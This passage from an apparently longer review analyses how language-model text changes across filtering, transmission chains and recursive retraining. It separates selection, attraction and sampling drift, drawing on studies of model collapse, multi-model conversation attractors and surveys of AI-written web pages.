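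Answer length is a simpler example. Suppose a model's answers average 120 words, with a standard deviation that stays at 20 in every round, and a filter accepts only answers of 70 to 130 words. The accepted answers average 110 words, so the next model, trained on them, also averages 110. The average falls to 106 and then 103 in the next two rounds, and it continues toward 100. A model that starts at 80 words also approaches 100. A filter that accepts only 90 to 110 words brings the first model's average down to 102 in one round, but the final average is still 100.

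Each model reproduces the average it learned, so the average changes only when the filter selects outputs for training. Someone who saw only these averages could easily conclude that models have an attractor at 100 words, especially since the changes shrink as the average approaches 100, a pattern Acerbi and colleagues found for individual items under attraction. But if the filter accepted 170 to 230 words instead, the average would go to 200.

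The image experiments by Wei and colleagues pass the same test. The same generator ended on airplanes when its output was filtered by one set of preferences and on cats when it was filtered by another, so the filter determined the end state. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because in three repeated runs with a second type of image generator, the share of airplanes after ten rounds was always between 58.3% and 59.0%.

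A filter can also bring in knowledge that the model lacks. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) reports an arithmetic experiment in which a model trained on 10 million unchecked synthetic examples did worse than the model that had generated them, but filtering with a perfect verifier nearly doubled accuracy. Yi and colleagues trained an image generator on only 500 handwritten digits and retrained it for 40 rounds on filtered output. Its digits became sharp, while those from a generator retrained without the filter degraded badly. Yi and colleagues also show that the early gains from a biased verifier level off and may reverse, because the models converge on the verifier's errors along with its knowledge.

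### Publishing what is typical

Riis examines what happens to patterns that are too long for a model to capture. In the endless text 00110011…, the last two symbols always determine the next one. A program that uses only the previous symbol assigns 0 and 1 equal probability at every step, so it generates random strings. Riis measures the loss by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average number of extra bits needed to encode the real text with the program's probabilities. In this example, it is 1 bit for each block of three symbols.

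Riis's second theorem compares two ways of publishing. Under "descriptive" publication, writers recycle or generate typical text without applying any standard of quality. Only text that the short-sighted program could have written is then stable. If 80% of the new text in each round is recycled blocks and the program writes the other 20%, each round removes a fifth of the remaining longer structure, leaving 11% after ten rounds.

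Under "normative" publication, writers apply a standard, such as a valid proof or a passed test. If the standard requires patterns that the program cannot produce, some of the longer structure survives. The divergence is at most L log₂ s bits, where L is the number of extra symbols in a block and s is the alphabet size. In Riis's example, with a five-symbol alphabet and blocks two symbols longer than the program can handle, the limit is 2 log₂ 5, or about 4.64 bits. After 40 generations, the divergence was 2.57 bits under normative publication and less than 0.00001 bits under descriptive publication.

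This comparison is weaker evidence for selection than it seems. The normative writers supplied 80% of the new text from a fixed outside source instead of choosing among generated outputs, so they are more like a supply of fresh human data. Both runs also began with text from a short-sighted program, so the descriptive run had little long-range structure to lose. The loss that the theorem describes under descriptive publication is a transformation, because it comes from what the program cannot reproduce rather than from any passage's advantage over another.

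Riis analyses a true filter elsewhere in the paper. If w is the probability that a text will eventually pass a check after a given next word, filtering multiplies that word's probability by w and divides by the average w. This is again the replicator equation. Riis applied such a filter to the program trained on Conan Doyle, keeping continuations that could run for five more words without falling back on a shorter context. The text stayed within familiar three-word sequences for longer but became more repetitive. Riis adds that publishing only finished proofs or working code helps later models imitate the results but removes the failed attempts from which they could learn how to search.

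### Are the outputs replicators?

Each model writes new text, but the replicator equation still makes filtered outputs look like Dawkins's memes. The equation requires only that each model produce each kind of output in the same proportion as in its training data.

Real models reproduce their training data imperfectly. Wei and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and news stories on four topics. In one run, 90% of each training set was real news split equally among the topics, so world news made up at least 22.5% of the training text. A classifier labelled only about 12% of GPT-2's output as world news. Transformation therefore lowered its share by at least ten percentage points, and the topics came out unequal even when the team used no filtered text. Selection could still outweigh this bias. When the training data was all curated output and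 the users liked sport, sports stories exceeded 90% within ten rounds.

Imperfect reproduction can also weaken the filter. The second image generator's pictures became blurrier with each round, so the classifier's labels were less certain and gave less basis for choosing between them. Wei and colleagues say this is why airplanes reached only about 60% in ten rounds.

Selection acts on whatever the filter can detect. Wei and colleagues show that if two outputs have the same features, filtering cannot distinguish them, and neither one's dominance is stable. A filter that scores only the choice of illustration will spread pizza examples however they are worded, which again makes dispositions better candidates for replicators than passages. Whole models qualify as replicators more easily, since anyone with the weights can copy them exactly. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking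 Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the relevant units of selection are trained models and their lineages, which developers copy, modify, distil or abandon.

Selection can push a trait that varies by degree well beyond its original range, even though it cannot favour outputs that a model never produces. Suppose answers again average 100 words with a standard deviation of 20, and a filter keeps the longest tenth. The kept answers average 135 words. If each new model's answers spread just as widely around the new average, the average reaches 205 words after three rounds. The first model would produce an answer that long less than once in ten million. The filter sets the direction of change, but the average rises that far only because each model generalises beyond the answers it was trained on. If the models reproduced only the lengths they had seen, the average could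 never exceed the longest answer in the first batch.

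## Experiments that pass text through unchanged models

The simplest way to see how a model changes text when its outputs aren't filtered is to have it repeatedly rewrite its own output. In a *transmission chain*, each participant receives a text from the previous one, reproduces it and passes on only the new version, as in the game of telephone. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) traces the method to Bartlett, who introduced it in 1932 to study how memories and stories change through repeated reproduction. To run a chain on a language model, researchers give the model a text and an instruction, then give its output and the same instruction to a fresh copy with no memory of the earlier steps.

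Each text in the chain has exactly one successor, so the selection term of the Price equation is zero for whole texts. The model is never retrained, so its tendencies are the same at every step. A change that recurs across chains must therefore be transformation. But these chains cannot show whether filtering the texts would outweigh that change, or whether a model trained on the final texts would reproduce it.

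### Fifty rewrites

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran 1,800 chains of 50 steps, using GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, two sizes of Llama 3 and two models from Mistral. In each chain, the model had to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, write a new text inspired by it, or continue it. The chains started from 20 human texts (scientific abstracts, news articles and social media comments), and the team ran each combination of model, instruction and starting text five times.

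One starting text was a furious message in which a Vietnam veteran called a former friend an "ignorant, arrogant, hypocritical blow-hard". After GPT-3.5 rephrased it 50 times, the message still ended the friendship, but politely. After 50 rounds of taking inspiration, it had become an essay on authentic connections, and after 50 continuations it was a eulogy for a dear friend.

The team scored every text on four properties. A classifier rated toxicity from 0 to 1, and a program based on a list of emotional words rated positivity from −1 to 1. A formula that counts long sentences and long words estimated difficulty as the years of schooling a reader would need. Length was the number of characters.

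To locate an attractor, Perez and colleagues fit a straight line through the chains' initial and final values:

final = I + s × initial

Applying the line again predicts the value after another 50 steps. If the slope s is between −1 and 1, repeated predictions settle at the attractor's position, I/(1 − s). The attractor's strength is 1 − |s|. Suppose texts that start at 500 characters end at 800, and texts that start at 2,000 end at 1,100. The slope is 300/1,500 = 0.2 and the intercept I is 700, so the attractor is at 700/0.8 = 875 characters and has a strength of 0.8. Another 50 steps would bring the two groups to 860 and 920.

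A strength of 0.8 is the combined effect of 50 steps. If the pull is the same at every step, each rewrite closes only about 3% of the gap, which adds 12 characters to a text of 500. A mild filter could undo that. For example, if lengths follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 300 characters, discarding the longest 5% of texts lowers the average by about 33 characters.

Attractors were stronger when instructions were looser. "Continue" had the strongest attractors and "rephrase" the weakest, with an estimated difference in strength of 0.22 to 0.42. These tasks differ in other ways too, so the team also asked Llama 3 8B for changes ranging from "very minor" to "radical". Larger requested changes again produced stronger attractors for every property except length. Toxicity had stronger attractors than the other three properties, and it quickly fell to nearly zero.

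Instruction tuning, the training that turns a text-continuing model into an assistant, moved some of the attractors. In the two models compared before and after tuning, the tuned versions settled on shorter and more difficult texts. Tuning barely moved the attractors for toxicity and positivity, but it made the toxicity attractor stronger.

The first rewrite can be a poor predictor of later ones in the chain. When the models took inspiration from texts, Mistral 7B's first outputs were less toxic than Llama 3 8B's, but after nine steps Llama's were much less toxic.

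### What a straight line can miss

Every combination of model, task and property gave a slope between −1 and 1, which the method counts as an attractor. This doesn't by itself show that texts converge, because the slope measures how much a text's final value depends on its starting value, and that dependence can weaken without texts gathering around any one value. If final positivity were scattered randomly between −1 and 1 regardless of the starting text, the slope would be zero and the method would report an attractor at 0 with full strength. Measurement error also lowers the slope. If a fifth of the variation in the initial scores is error, even a chain that preserves positivity perfectly will have a slope of about 0.8.

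The line does help to rule out pure sampling drift, which would give a slope of 1 and a strength of zero.

A single fitted line also cannot describe two attractors. In the Llama 3 chains, positivity ended up in two peaks. Suppose half of all texts end at −0.9 and half at 0.9, regardless of where they began. The fitted line puts a single attractor at 0, where no texts end. If texts that start at −0.5 end at −0.9 and texts that start at 0.5 end at 0.9, the slope is 1.8 and the method finds no attractor, although there are two, as in Henrich and Boyd's Moon model. Perez and colleagues report a lower attractor for positivity in Llama 3 8B than in four of the other models, but this may only mean that more of its texts ended in the negative peak.

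The team checked the method by estimating attractors from the first ten steps and comparing them with the texts at step 50, which had moved in the predicted direction. The results changed little when the team used 100 starting texts or reworded the instructions. The directions of change are therefore fairly secure, but an attractor's strength means little unless the spread of the final texts is also known.

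Exact wording may keep changing even if a text's general properties settle. Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, had four models rephrase single sentences 50 times in a row. When the models always chose the most likely next token, their outputs typically began to repeat in a loop within a few steps. Qwen2.5, for instance, alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". When the models sampled at a temperature of 0.7, they kept producing new sentences for much longer.

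### Tone converges, facts disappear

A newer model shows clearer attraction than the old ones in those experiments. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) ran 100-step chains on Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash, instructing it to share the important parts of a text with the next AI agent. In one study, they wrote ten versions of a passage on artificial sweeteners, from very hedged ("speculative") to absurdly certain ("mathematical fact"), and ran each version 100 times.

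On a ten-point scale of assertiveness, the versions started between 2.4 (hedged) and 7.2 (confident) and all ended near 4.4. The range shrank from 4.81 points to 0.60. Individual chains also converged, since the reported effect size implies that their final scores typically varied by only about half a point. Convergence from different starting texts is evidence of an attractor, and it avoids the ambiguity of a slope alone.

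Another of their studies began with a balanced text on data privacy that attributed three views to different people. Many of the final texts instead presented the subject as a framework with pillars or principles. The average score for this change, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 1.33 to 3.29. This is misleading, because the final scores had a standard deviation of 1.88, close to the maximum of 1.98 possible with that average, so most chains must have ended near 1 or near 5. The source had no numbered or bulleted lists, but the final texts contained an average of 1.13, and the appearance of a new form points to attraction.

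The results for facts were different. Ghafouri and Ferrara tracked 26 details in an invented news story about library renovations, and only about nine survived, with most losses in the first 20 steps. Every final text included the city's name and 30% included the 6–3 council vote, while hedges typically disappeared after one step. The instruction encouraged some of this loss by asking only for the important parts, and the story shrank from 195 words to about 50.

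The facts within a text undergo selection, even though a chain excludes selection between texts. The model either copies a detail such as "$4.7 million" or drops it, and some details survive more often than others. Lost details did not return when the last model rewrote the story for a human reader.

The same applies to an earlier experiment by Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*. According to Perez and colleagues' summary, the chains showed human-like biases involving gender stereotypes, threats, and social and biological information, and often favoured negative content over positive. Such biases act as selection when they determine which details a model keeps. But the preference for negative content need not extend to tone. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains, emotional language became weaker, especially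 when it expressed morally charged negative emotions.

### Reading off a prior

Griffiths and Kalish proved that a chain of suitable Bayesian learners converges on their prior. Zhu and Griffiths use this result to measure GPT-4's priors. For men's lifespans, they give the model a man's current age and ask it to predict his age at death. If the answer is 80, a program draws a random age between 1 and 80 for the next question. After enough rounds, the answers from many chains should be distributed like the prior. They also apply the method to the length of poems, the reigns of pharaohs, and events with no historical record, such as the arrival of superhuman AI.

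Zhu and Griffiths tested one of these priors against GPT-4's separate judgments of how strongly a protein switches a gene on or off, and the results modestly support the method. They compared GPT-4's estimates with those of Bayesian models. For proteins that switch a gene on, the model with the prior from the chains correlated with GPT-4's estimates at 0.86, against 0.85 for a model that treated all strengths as equally likely. For proteins that switch a gene off, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.72, but the prior from the chains gave a slightly larger average error.

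The coin-flip chains could have ended near 0 or 1 by chance. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) presents a way to check such results. If a model only repeats the proportion of heads it sees, a chain that starts with three heads in ten flips has a 30% chance of ending on all heads. Chains from a model with a real prior should end alike wherever they start.

Cui and Yu varied the starting number of heads, and GPT-4o-mini's chains matched what pure repetition predicts. Its extreme results therefore reflect drift rather than a prior favoring biased coins. The chains of Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gathered around 0.5 from every start, as attraction predicts. GPT-4o's chains all ended on heads because the model avoided predicting zero heads, so a chain could escape from all tails but not from all heads. Cui and Yu did not test the original GPT-4, so its coin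 result remains ambiguous. In the lifespan task, however, the starting age did not affect where any model's chains ended.

### Models in conversation

Two copies of a model can also talk to each other, again without a filter or retraining. Unlike in a chain, each copy sees the whole conversation, so its earlier replies continue to influence it.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) describes 200 conversations between copies of the model, each 30 turns long and with no set task. In at least 90% of them, the copies soon began discussing consciousness. Then they typically thanked each other profusely and finally turned to spiritual themes, emoji and near-silence. One transcript contains 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor and had not intentionally trained the model for it. When the copies could end the conversation, they ended it after about seven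 turns, before reaching the "spiritual bliss" stage.

Conversations that all open with a greeting are weak evidence about whether different starting points converge. Anthropic's automated tests are better evidence because they gave the model specific tasks, some of them harmful. About 13% of these tests still reached the bliss state within 50 turns. Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* attributes this to a slight bias towards bliss-related subjects, which is nearly invisible in one reply but compounds when the model builds on its own output.

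Later models settle on other themes. According to *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, which summarises Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, 32% of Claude Opus 4.1's conversations ended in bliss, but none did in the versions tested from 4.5 onwards. Most conversations between copies of Opus 4.6 dwindled to single emoji. In 55% of Mythos Preview's conversations, the copies repeatedly discussed their inability to stop. The Alignment Forum post *models have some pretty funny attractor states* reports that copies of GPT 5.2 tend to start engineering projects, such as repeated revisions of a "Growth Contract" for a nonexistent user.

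The bliss state also occurs in models other than Claude. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) found it in four of seven models: Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not enter it. The paper's definition of bliss includes a final phase of "symbolic compression", so it may cover some endings that Anthropic would classify as emoji collapse.

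Different models reach different end states even from the same opening, so the end state must depend partly on the model. Ko and Geiping (2026) show this with debates on 20 controversial topics in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*. They converted each reply into a list of numbers that represents its content and style, then subtracted the average for its topic. When a model debated a copy of itself, its final replies on different topics were more like each other than like any other model's.

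When two different models debated, their final replies were on average 24% closer together than when each debated itself, but the influence was unequal. GPT-4.1 nano moved 67% of the way towards its partners' usual end points, while Claude Haiku 4.5 moved only 27%. Opinions did not simply follow style, as several models softened the position they had been told to defend while Grok 4.1 remained strongly supportive throughout.

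A conversation can also change the views a model expresses afterwards. When Lopez-Sola and colleagues asked six models survey questions with a finished conversation still in the prompt, the models described the world as safer and more alive than before, and more often endorsed moral relativism. A new conversation starts without this shift because the weights are unchanged. Lopez-Sola and colleagues propose making the shift permanent by fine-tuning a model to behave as it does after such a conversation.

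## Experiments that retrain models on their own text

In a transmission chain, the text changes while the model stays the same. Retraining the model each round shows whether the next model learns the changed text and whether small changes accumulate. Most researchers who do this are looking for collapse, so they measure how well each model still predicts human writing.

### Replacing the original text or keeping it

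Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues ran the best-known of these experiments in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), using OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text cut into blocks of 64 tokens, had it predict what followed each block, and trained the next model on those predictions alone. Over the generations, the models' *perplexity* on real Wikipedia text rose from 20 to 28. A perplexity of 20 means a model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued writing about architecture, while a model nine generations later listed jackrabbits by the colour of their tails.

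When each training set also included a random 10% of the original text, performance declined only slightly. (Those models also made ten passes over their data instead of five, so the original text may not deserve all the credit.)

Shumailov and colleagues attribute collapse mainly to sampling drift, but they generated text with beam search, which involves little chance. It kept the five most probable continuations at each step and returned the most probable one at the end. This procedure tends to drop rare words, even if the model has learned their frequencies perfectly. The loss of rare words is therefore at least partly a transformation, like the effect of a low sampling temperature.

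Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that new text on the web doesn't delete the old. They trained models of 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written. Each model then wrote a new set of the same size, which either replaced the previous data or joined it. These are the perplexities of the smallest model, calculated from the losses they report:

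| Training data | Round 1 | Round 4 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New stories replace the old | 6.2 | 10.9 | 18.4 |
| The same, with more stories each round | 6.2 | 8.8 | – |
| New stories join the old | 6.2 | 5.7 | – |
| New stories replace the old, temperature 0.3 | 6.2 | 337 | about 19,000 |

The second row rules out the size of the training set as the main reason that keeping old data helps. The models in the last row learned from just as many stories as those in the first row, so sampling drift can't explain why they did so much worse.

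In a parallel experiment with pictures of faces, the error still grew slowly even when the old data was kept, and details such as glasses seemed to disappear from the generated faces.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also prove that in linear regression, a simpler kind of model, the error after n rounds is n times the first model's error when new data replace old. When data accumulate, the i-th model's mistakes affect only 1/i of the pool, and the total error after n rounds is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n² times the first model's. This multiplier never exceeds 1.65.

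That limit holds only if the mistakes are random, so that they partly cancel. If every model were biased in the same direction, the biases would add up as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which reaches 2.9 after ten rounds and 5.2 after a hundred, and has no upper limit. Accumulation therefore slows attraction but doesn't stop it. For example, the earlier rewriting model adds a word to 5% of the passages that lack it and drops it from 2% of those that have it. If all the old passages stay in the training set, the word's share rises from 10% to 18% in ten rounds, instead of to 42%, but it still approaches 71%.

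### When the same luck returns every round

Some very fast collapses come from reusing random numbers. A program that samples text uses random numbers determined by a starting number called the *seed*. *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) found that vLLM, a common program for running language models, can give every prompt in a batch the same random draws if the researcher sets one seed for the whole batch. Words favored by those draws then appear at the same position in unrelated texts. If the next generation uses the same seed, the draws favor the same words again, and retraining has already made those words more probable.

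Liu and Han retrained eight models of 1 to 4 billion parameters. When the prompts shared a single reused seed, the proportion of unique four-word sequences fell from about 0.98 to between 0.045 and 0.38 within three generations in seven of the models. In one StableLM model, every sample ended up containing the same phrase. When each prompt had its own seed, the proportion stayed at or above 0.98 in all seven models.

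A researcher who reran the experiment with the same seed would get nearly the same result and could easily mistake the winning phrase for an attractor. Repeating a run tests for chance only if the random numbers change. The problem also occurs in published work. In data released from a retraining experiment with Gemma-2-27B, three quarters of the texts from one round appear 54 to 60 times each, which is about what a shared seed would produce.

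With separate seeds, five of the eight models changed slowly. The other three became incoherent, and one wrote mostly strings of brackets and punctuation by the third generation. Their diversity scores stayed high because no two strings were alike.

### One round at a larger scale

In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained over 1,000 models from scratch, with up to 3 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens. They had Mistral-7B either rephrase web pages or write textbook chapters on topics taken from web pages. Models trained only on rephrased pages predicted human text about as well as models trained on the original pages. Models trained on one third rephrased and two thirds original text reached the same performance 5 to 10 times faster when there was plenty of data. Models trained only on the textbooks did notably worse.

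A rephrased page keeps much of what its human author wrote, while a generated textbook chapter comes mostly from the model. This fits Perez and colleagues' finding that looser instructions gave models' own tendencies more influence in transmission chains. But Kang and colleagues trained only one generation on model output, so they couldn't observe whether the damage compounds over several generations.

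Real training sets also contain text from several models. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models of 8 and 70 billion parameters on answers to the same questions, written by people, by Llama alone or by four different models. They then measured the perplexity of the resulting models' answers under the original model, where a lower value means more predictable text. For the smaller Llama, perplexity was 1.30 before fine-tuning, 1.26 after training on its own answers, 1.38 after training on the mixture and 2.68 after training on human answers.

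Mixing sources thus seems to counteract narrowing, although part of the effect is that Llama assigns low probability to answers typical of other models. The models' habits could still converge if they all train on one another's answers for many generations. One clear benefit was that models trained on the mixture predicted human answers better than models trained on Llama's answers alone.

### Ten generations of Llama and Mistral

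The most useful experiment for distinguishing selection from attraction is in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, where Guo, Wu and Yiu varied both the starting text and the filter. They ran Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B for ten generations, with five runs per condition. In each generation, the current model wrote 50,000 continuations of short prompts at a temperature of 0.8 and a top-p of 0.95. After any filtering, they fine-tuned the *original* base model on this text to get the next model, so only text passed from one generation to the next.

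The starting text was either 50,000 ordinary passages or 50,000 passages from an artificial grammar with no irregular verbs and a fixed position for each role in a sentence. One filter condition kept every passage, another kept a random 70%, and a third kept the 70% that a larger model, Llama-2-13B, scored highest. The scores measured whether a reader could answer questions from the passage, whether its statements were consistent, and whether a summary kept its meaning.

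Their main measure, σ, captures how systematically form follows meaning. "Anna handed a letter to Tom" and "The nurse passed a cup to the patient" have the same roles (a giver, a thing given and a recipient) and the same grammatical pattern. "Anna handed Tom a letter" has the same roles in a different pattern. For many pairs of sentences, Guo and colleagues calculate a distance in meaning, based on the roles, and a distance in form, based on the number of edits that turn one pattern into the other. σ is the rank correlation between the two distances. It is 1 if sentences closer in meaning are always closer in form, and 0 if the distances are unrelated. Human-written text scores about 0.43.

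| Llama-2 | Start | Generation 3 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text, no filter | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Very regular text, no filter | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Ordinary text, random filter | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Ordinary text, quality filter | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.48 |

Guo and colleagues consider the rise and fall in the first row their most important result, because ordinary accounts of model collapse predict only a decline. They explain it with a theory from research on human language, which holds that learning a language from limited examples makes it more regular, but that only the need to communicate keeps its distinctions from disappearing. The variety of meanings in the text barely changed during the first three generations and then fell sharply, which fits this explanation.

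The second row is supposed to rule out the simpler explanation that the first few generations just clean up messy text. The rise from 0.52 to 0.54 is small, so it is weak evidence against that explanation. Five runs of the unfiltered condition ended between 0.29 and 0.33.

### Regular verbs and rare constructions

Irregular English verb forms became 42.7% less common over the ten generations. "Wringed" was replacing "wrung" by the third generation, but the much more common "went" was not regularized until the tenth, when forms such as "goed" appeared. Verbs also became more regular in German and Turkish.

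These changes are the experiment's clearest evidence of attraction. Nothing filtered the passages, so selection among them can't have caused the changes, and chance would not favour regular forms in two models and three languages. "Wringed" is probably not strictly an absent form, since the base model may have seen it in pretraining, but the models kept producing it where people write "wrung".

Rare constructions also declined the most. Guo and colleagues sorted 50 sentence constructions by frequency and measured the *entropy* of each quarter. A construction that makes up a share p of all constructions adds −p log₂ p to the total entropy, so one that drops from 1% to 0.2% keeps about 27% of its contribution. By generation ten, the rarest quarter had kept 32% of its entropy and the most common quarter 88%. Rhetorical questions and sentences like "It was Mary who left" disappeared early, while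 simple sentences with a subject, verb and object lasted.

The position paper *Losing our Tail, Again* (2025) attributes such losses to a technological selection that, unlike natural evolution, tends to reduce the diversity of language instead of reshaping it. Here, though, every passage entered the next training set, and the models produced rare constructions less often than those appeared in their training data, so the loss is transformation rather than selection in the terms of the Price equation.

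Sampling drift can't explain much of it. If an average passage has 200 tokens, 50,000 passages contain roughly half a million sentences. A construction that occurs in one sentence in 10,000 would appear about 50 times, and chance would typically raise or lower that number by 14% a round, with either direction equally likely. Temperature and top-p, which both suppress unlikely words, are more plausible causes.

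Counting constructions could also miss changes within them. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) retrained an image generator on pictures of clothing and accessories, adding noise to some of its outputs. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled over a fifth of the pictures as bags, but the share of the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of its original value.

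### Attraction and selection in the same runs

Without a filter, the gap in σ between ordinary and very regular text shrank from 0.11 to 0.02. This convergence suggests attraction, and repeated runs ended close together, which sampling drift would not predict. But when the ordinary-text runs ended, σ was 0.31 and still falling by about 0.02 a generation, so its final value may be some distance lower. Convergence in σ also doesn't identify a favoured form, because texts that lose their structure in different ways can get the same score. The regular verbs are better evidence of attraction to a particular form, because the form that the models favour is known.

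The results with the quality filter show selection. It removed as much text as the random filter, but σ ended at 0.48 with the quality filter and 0.33 with the random one, so the difference came from which passages were removed. When Guo and colleagues used Flan-T5-XL, a model from another family, to score the passages, σ ended at 0.47.

They measured σ on text that had just passed the filter, which could have inflated it. In the first generation, when no model had yet learned from filtered text, filtering raised σ by only 0.01, from 0.43 to 0.44. The gap of 0.17 at generation ten must therefore be mostly inherited, unless the filter's immediate effect grew a great deal. A separate test of the models themselves supports this. When the models translated unfamiliar sentences into logical notation, accuracy fell from 34% to 21% without a filter but rose to 41% with the quality filter.

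Even with the quality filter, however, irregular verb forms declined by 15.3% and the vocabulary shrank by a fifth, so selection did not stop the attraction. The loss of irregular forms averages about 1.6% per generation over the ten generations, compared with about 5.4% without the filter. A filter that kept passages with irregular verbs 6% more often than other passages would have cancelled the unfiltered loss. Attraction in these models is thus consistent but weak, and a mild filter can outweigh it if it favours the trait being lost.

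Guo and colleagues tried only one kind of quality filter. Their scoring models were trained on human text and rewarded clear communication, so it isn't surprising that they kept the text closer to human writing. A filter for popularity or agreeable opinions might have let the grammar decay or pushed some other trait away from the human level. The researchers didn't test whether reversing what the filter rewarded would change the end state to match.

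### Fewer words, more evenly used

Guo and colleagues also report that the text's *Zipf exponent* fell from 1.07 to 0.82 without a filter, and interpret this as narrowing. By Zipf's law, the frequency of the r-th most common word is roughly proportional to 1/r^α, where the exponent α is close to 1 in most human text. With a lower exponent, frequency falls more slowly from common words to rare ones, so the distribution is flatter among the surviving words, which is the opposite of narrowing.

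The vocabulary shrank from 28,412 distinct words to 14,209, which supports the paper's conclusion, but the change in the Zipf exponent is evidence against it. If Zipf's law held exactly with the reported exponents and vocabulary sizes, the most common word would fall from 12.7% of the text to 3.8%, and the entropy of the word frequencies would rise from 9.4 to 11.7 bits despite the smaller vocabulary.

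A model retrained on its own text can lose rare words while also relying less on very common ones, such as "the" and "of". In *Richness Is Not Evenness*, Srivastava (2026) retrained GPT-2 on its own output for nine generations at a temperature of 1. By the end, samples of 13,000 words contained 24% fewer distinct words, and the probability that two randomly drawn words were the same had fallen by 47%. Srivastava also found that fine-tuning on human text can have the same two effects while the model gets better at predicting such text, so seeing them together isn't necessarily a sign of collapse.

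Whether GPT-2's output became more or less varied depended on the sampling temperature. Below about 0.93, its most common word became more dominant, and above about 1.04, even the number of distinct words grew. According to Srivastava, *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) showed that the direction also depended on the decoding method. The variety of word sequences rose under plain sampling and fell under all five other methods.

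These results make the falling exponent harder to explain. Guo and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.8, where GPT-2 used common words more, and they found an even lower exponent at 0.5. The discrepancy is unresolved, though it may come from differences in models and training methods, or from fitting an exponent to a whole vocabulary, which is a cruder measure than counting the common words directly. Developers choose the sampling temperature, so a trend in word frequencies at one temperature doesn't show that the model has a fixed tendency.

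### The same base model every time

Guo and colleagues started from the base model in each generation so that changes could be passed on only through the text. Their experiment therefore closely matches Griffiths and Kalish's proof, which requires every learner to have the same prior. Starting from the base model also gives that prior a lot of weight, because each model learned from roughly 10 million tokens of generated text, whereas Llama 2 was pretrained on 2 trillion, according to Gerstgrasser and colleagues.

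Guo and colleagues conclude that the text converges on the model's prior, but their figures fit this poorly. In their published algorithm, the base model writes the first round before any retraining, and that text had a σ of 0.43. If the prior is roughly what the base model writes, σ should have stayed near 0.43, but it fell to 0.31. Sampling temperature probably explains some of the drop, since σ ended at 0.37 with a temperature of 1 and 0.24 with a temperature of 0.5. Guo and colleagues argue that a lower temperature speeds up convergence on the same end state. They could check this by running the chains until the text stops changing.

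Resetting the model may matter less than it seems. When Liu and Han kept training the same StableLM model instead of returning to the base, its perplexity and phrase variety were about the same after three generations and stayed level through the fifth. However, they tested only one model, with 1.6 billion parameters, and did not measure grammar or opinions.

Llama-2 and Mistral-7B date from 2023 and are far weaker than the models that now write much of the web's new text. A stronger model may reproduce rare constructions more faithfully, which would weaken attraction, but its developers also train it much more on how to answer, which could create new tendencies. Commercial developers commonly pretrain a new model on a mix of human text and output from many older models. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained every generation from scratch, but their models had at most 125 million parameters.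 Kang and colleagues trained much larger models, but for only one round.

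## Observations of web text and of deployed models

Retraining also happens outside the laboratory, with far larger models and far more text, but nobody holds the starting text or the filters fixed. Researchers can survey thousands of web pages for signs of change or trace one unusual expression from model to model.

### How much of the web models write

In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) sampled web pages that the Internet Archive first saved between August 2022 and May 2025. They aimed for 10,000 addresses a month, took at most one per site, and kept English pages with a paragraph of at least 100 words. Pangram, a commercial detector, classified the text as written by a person, by an AI, or by a person with AI's help. The share involving AI rose from practically nothing before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to about 35% of new sites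 by mid-2025.

In the largest survey, Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026), Bestvater, Smith and colleagues sampled 490,000 English pages, 10,000 from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots. An open version of Pangram's detector found significant signs of AI writing or editing in 10% of the pages from July 2026 and in 35% of the pages dated after ChatGPT's release. However, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, and these are not a random subset of the web. The two figures are consistent if about a quarter of the crawl is newer than ChatGPT, or if dated pages involve AI more often than undated ones.

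A third count, Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, comes from a marketing agency and covers only articles and lists. According to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online*, Graphite ran three detectors on 55,400 of them and counted an article as AI-generated only if AI had written or helped write most of it.

| Survey | What it covers | Share involving AI |
|---|---|---|
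| Bestvater and colleagues | All pages in the July 2026 crawl | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Pages in that crawl dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Sites first archived around mid-2025 | 35% |
| Graphite | New articles and lists since early 2025 | About 50% |
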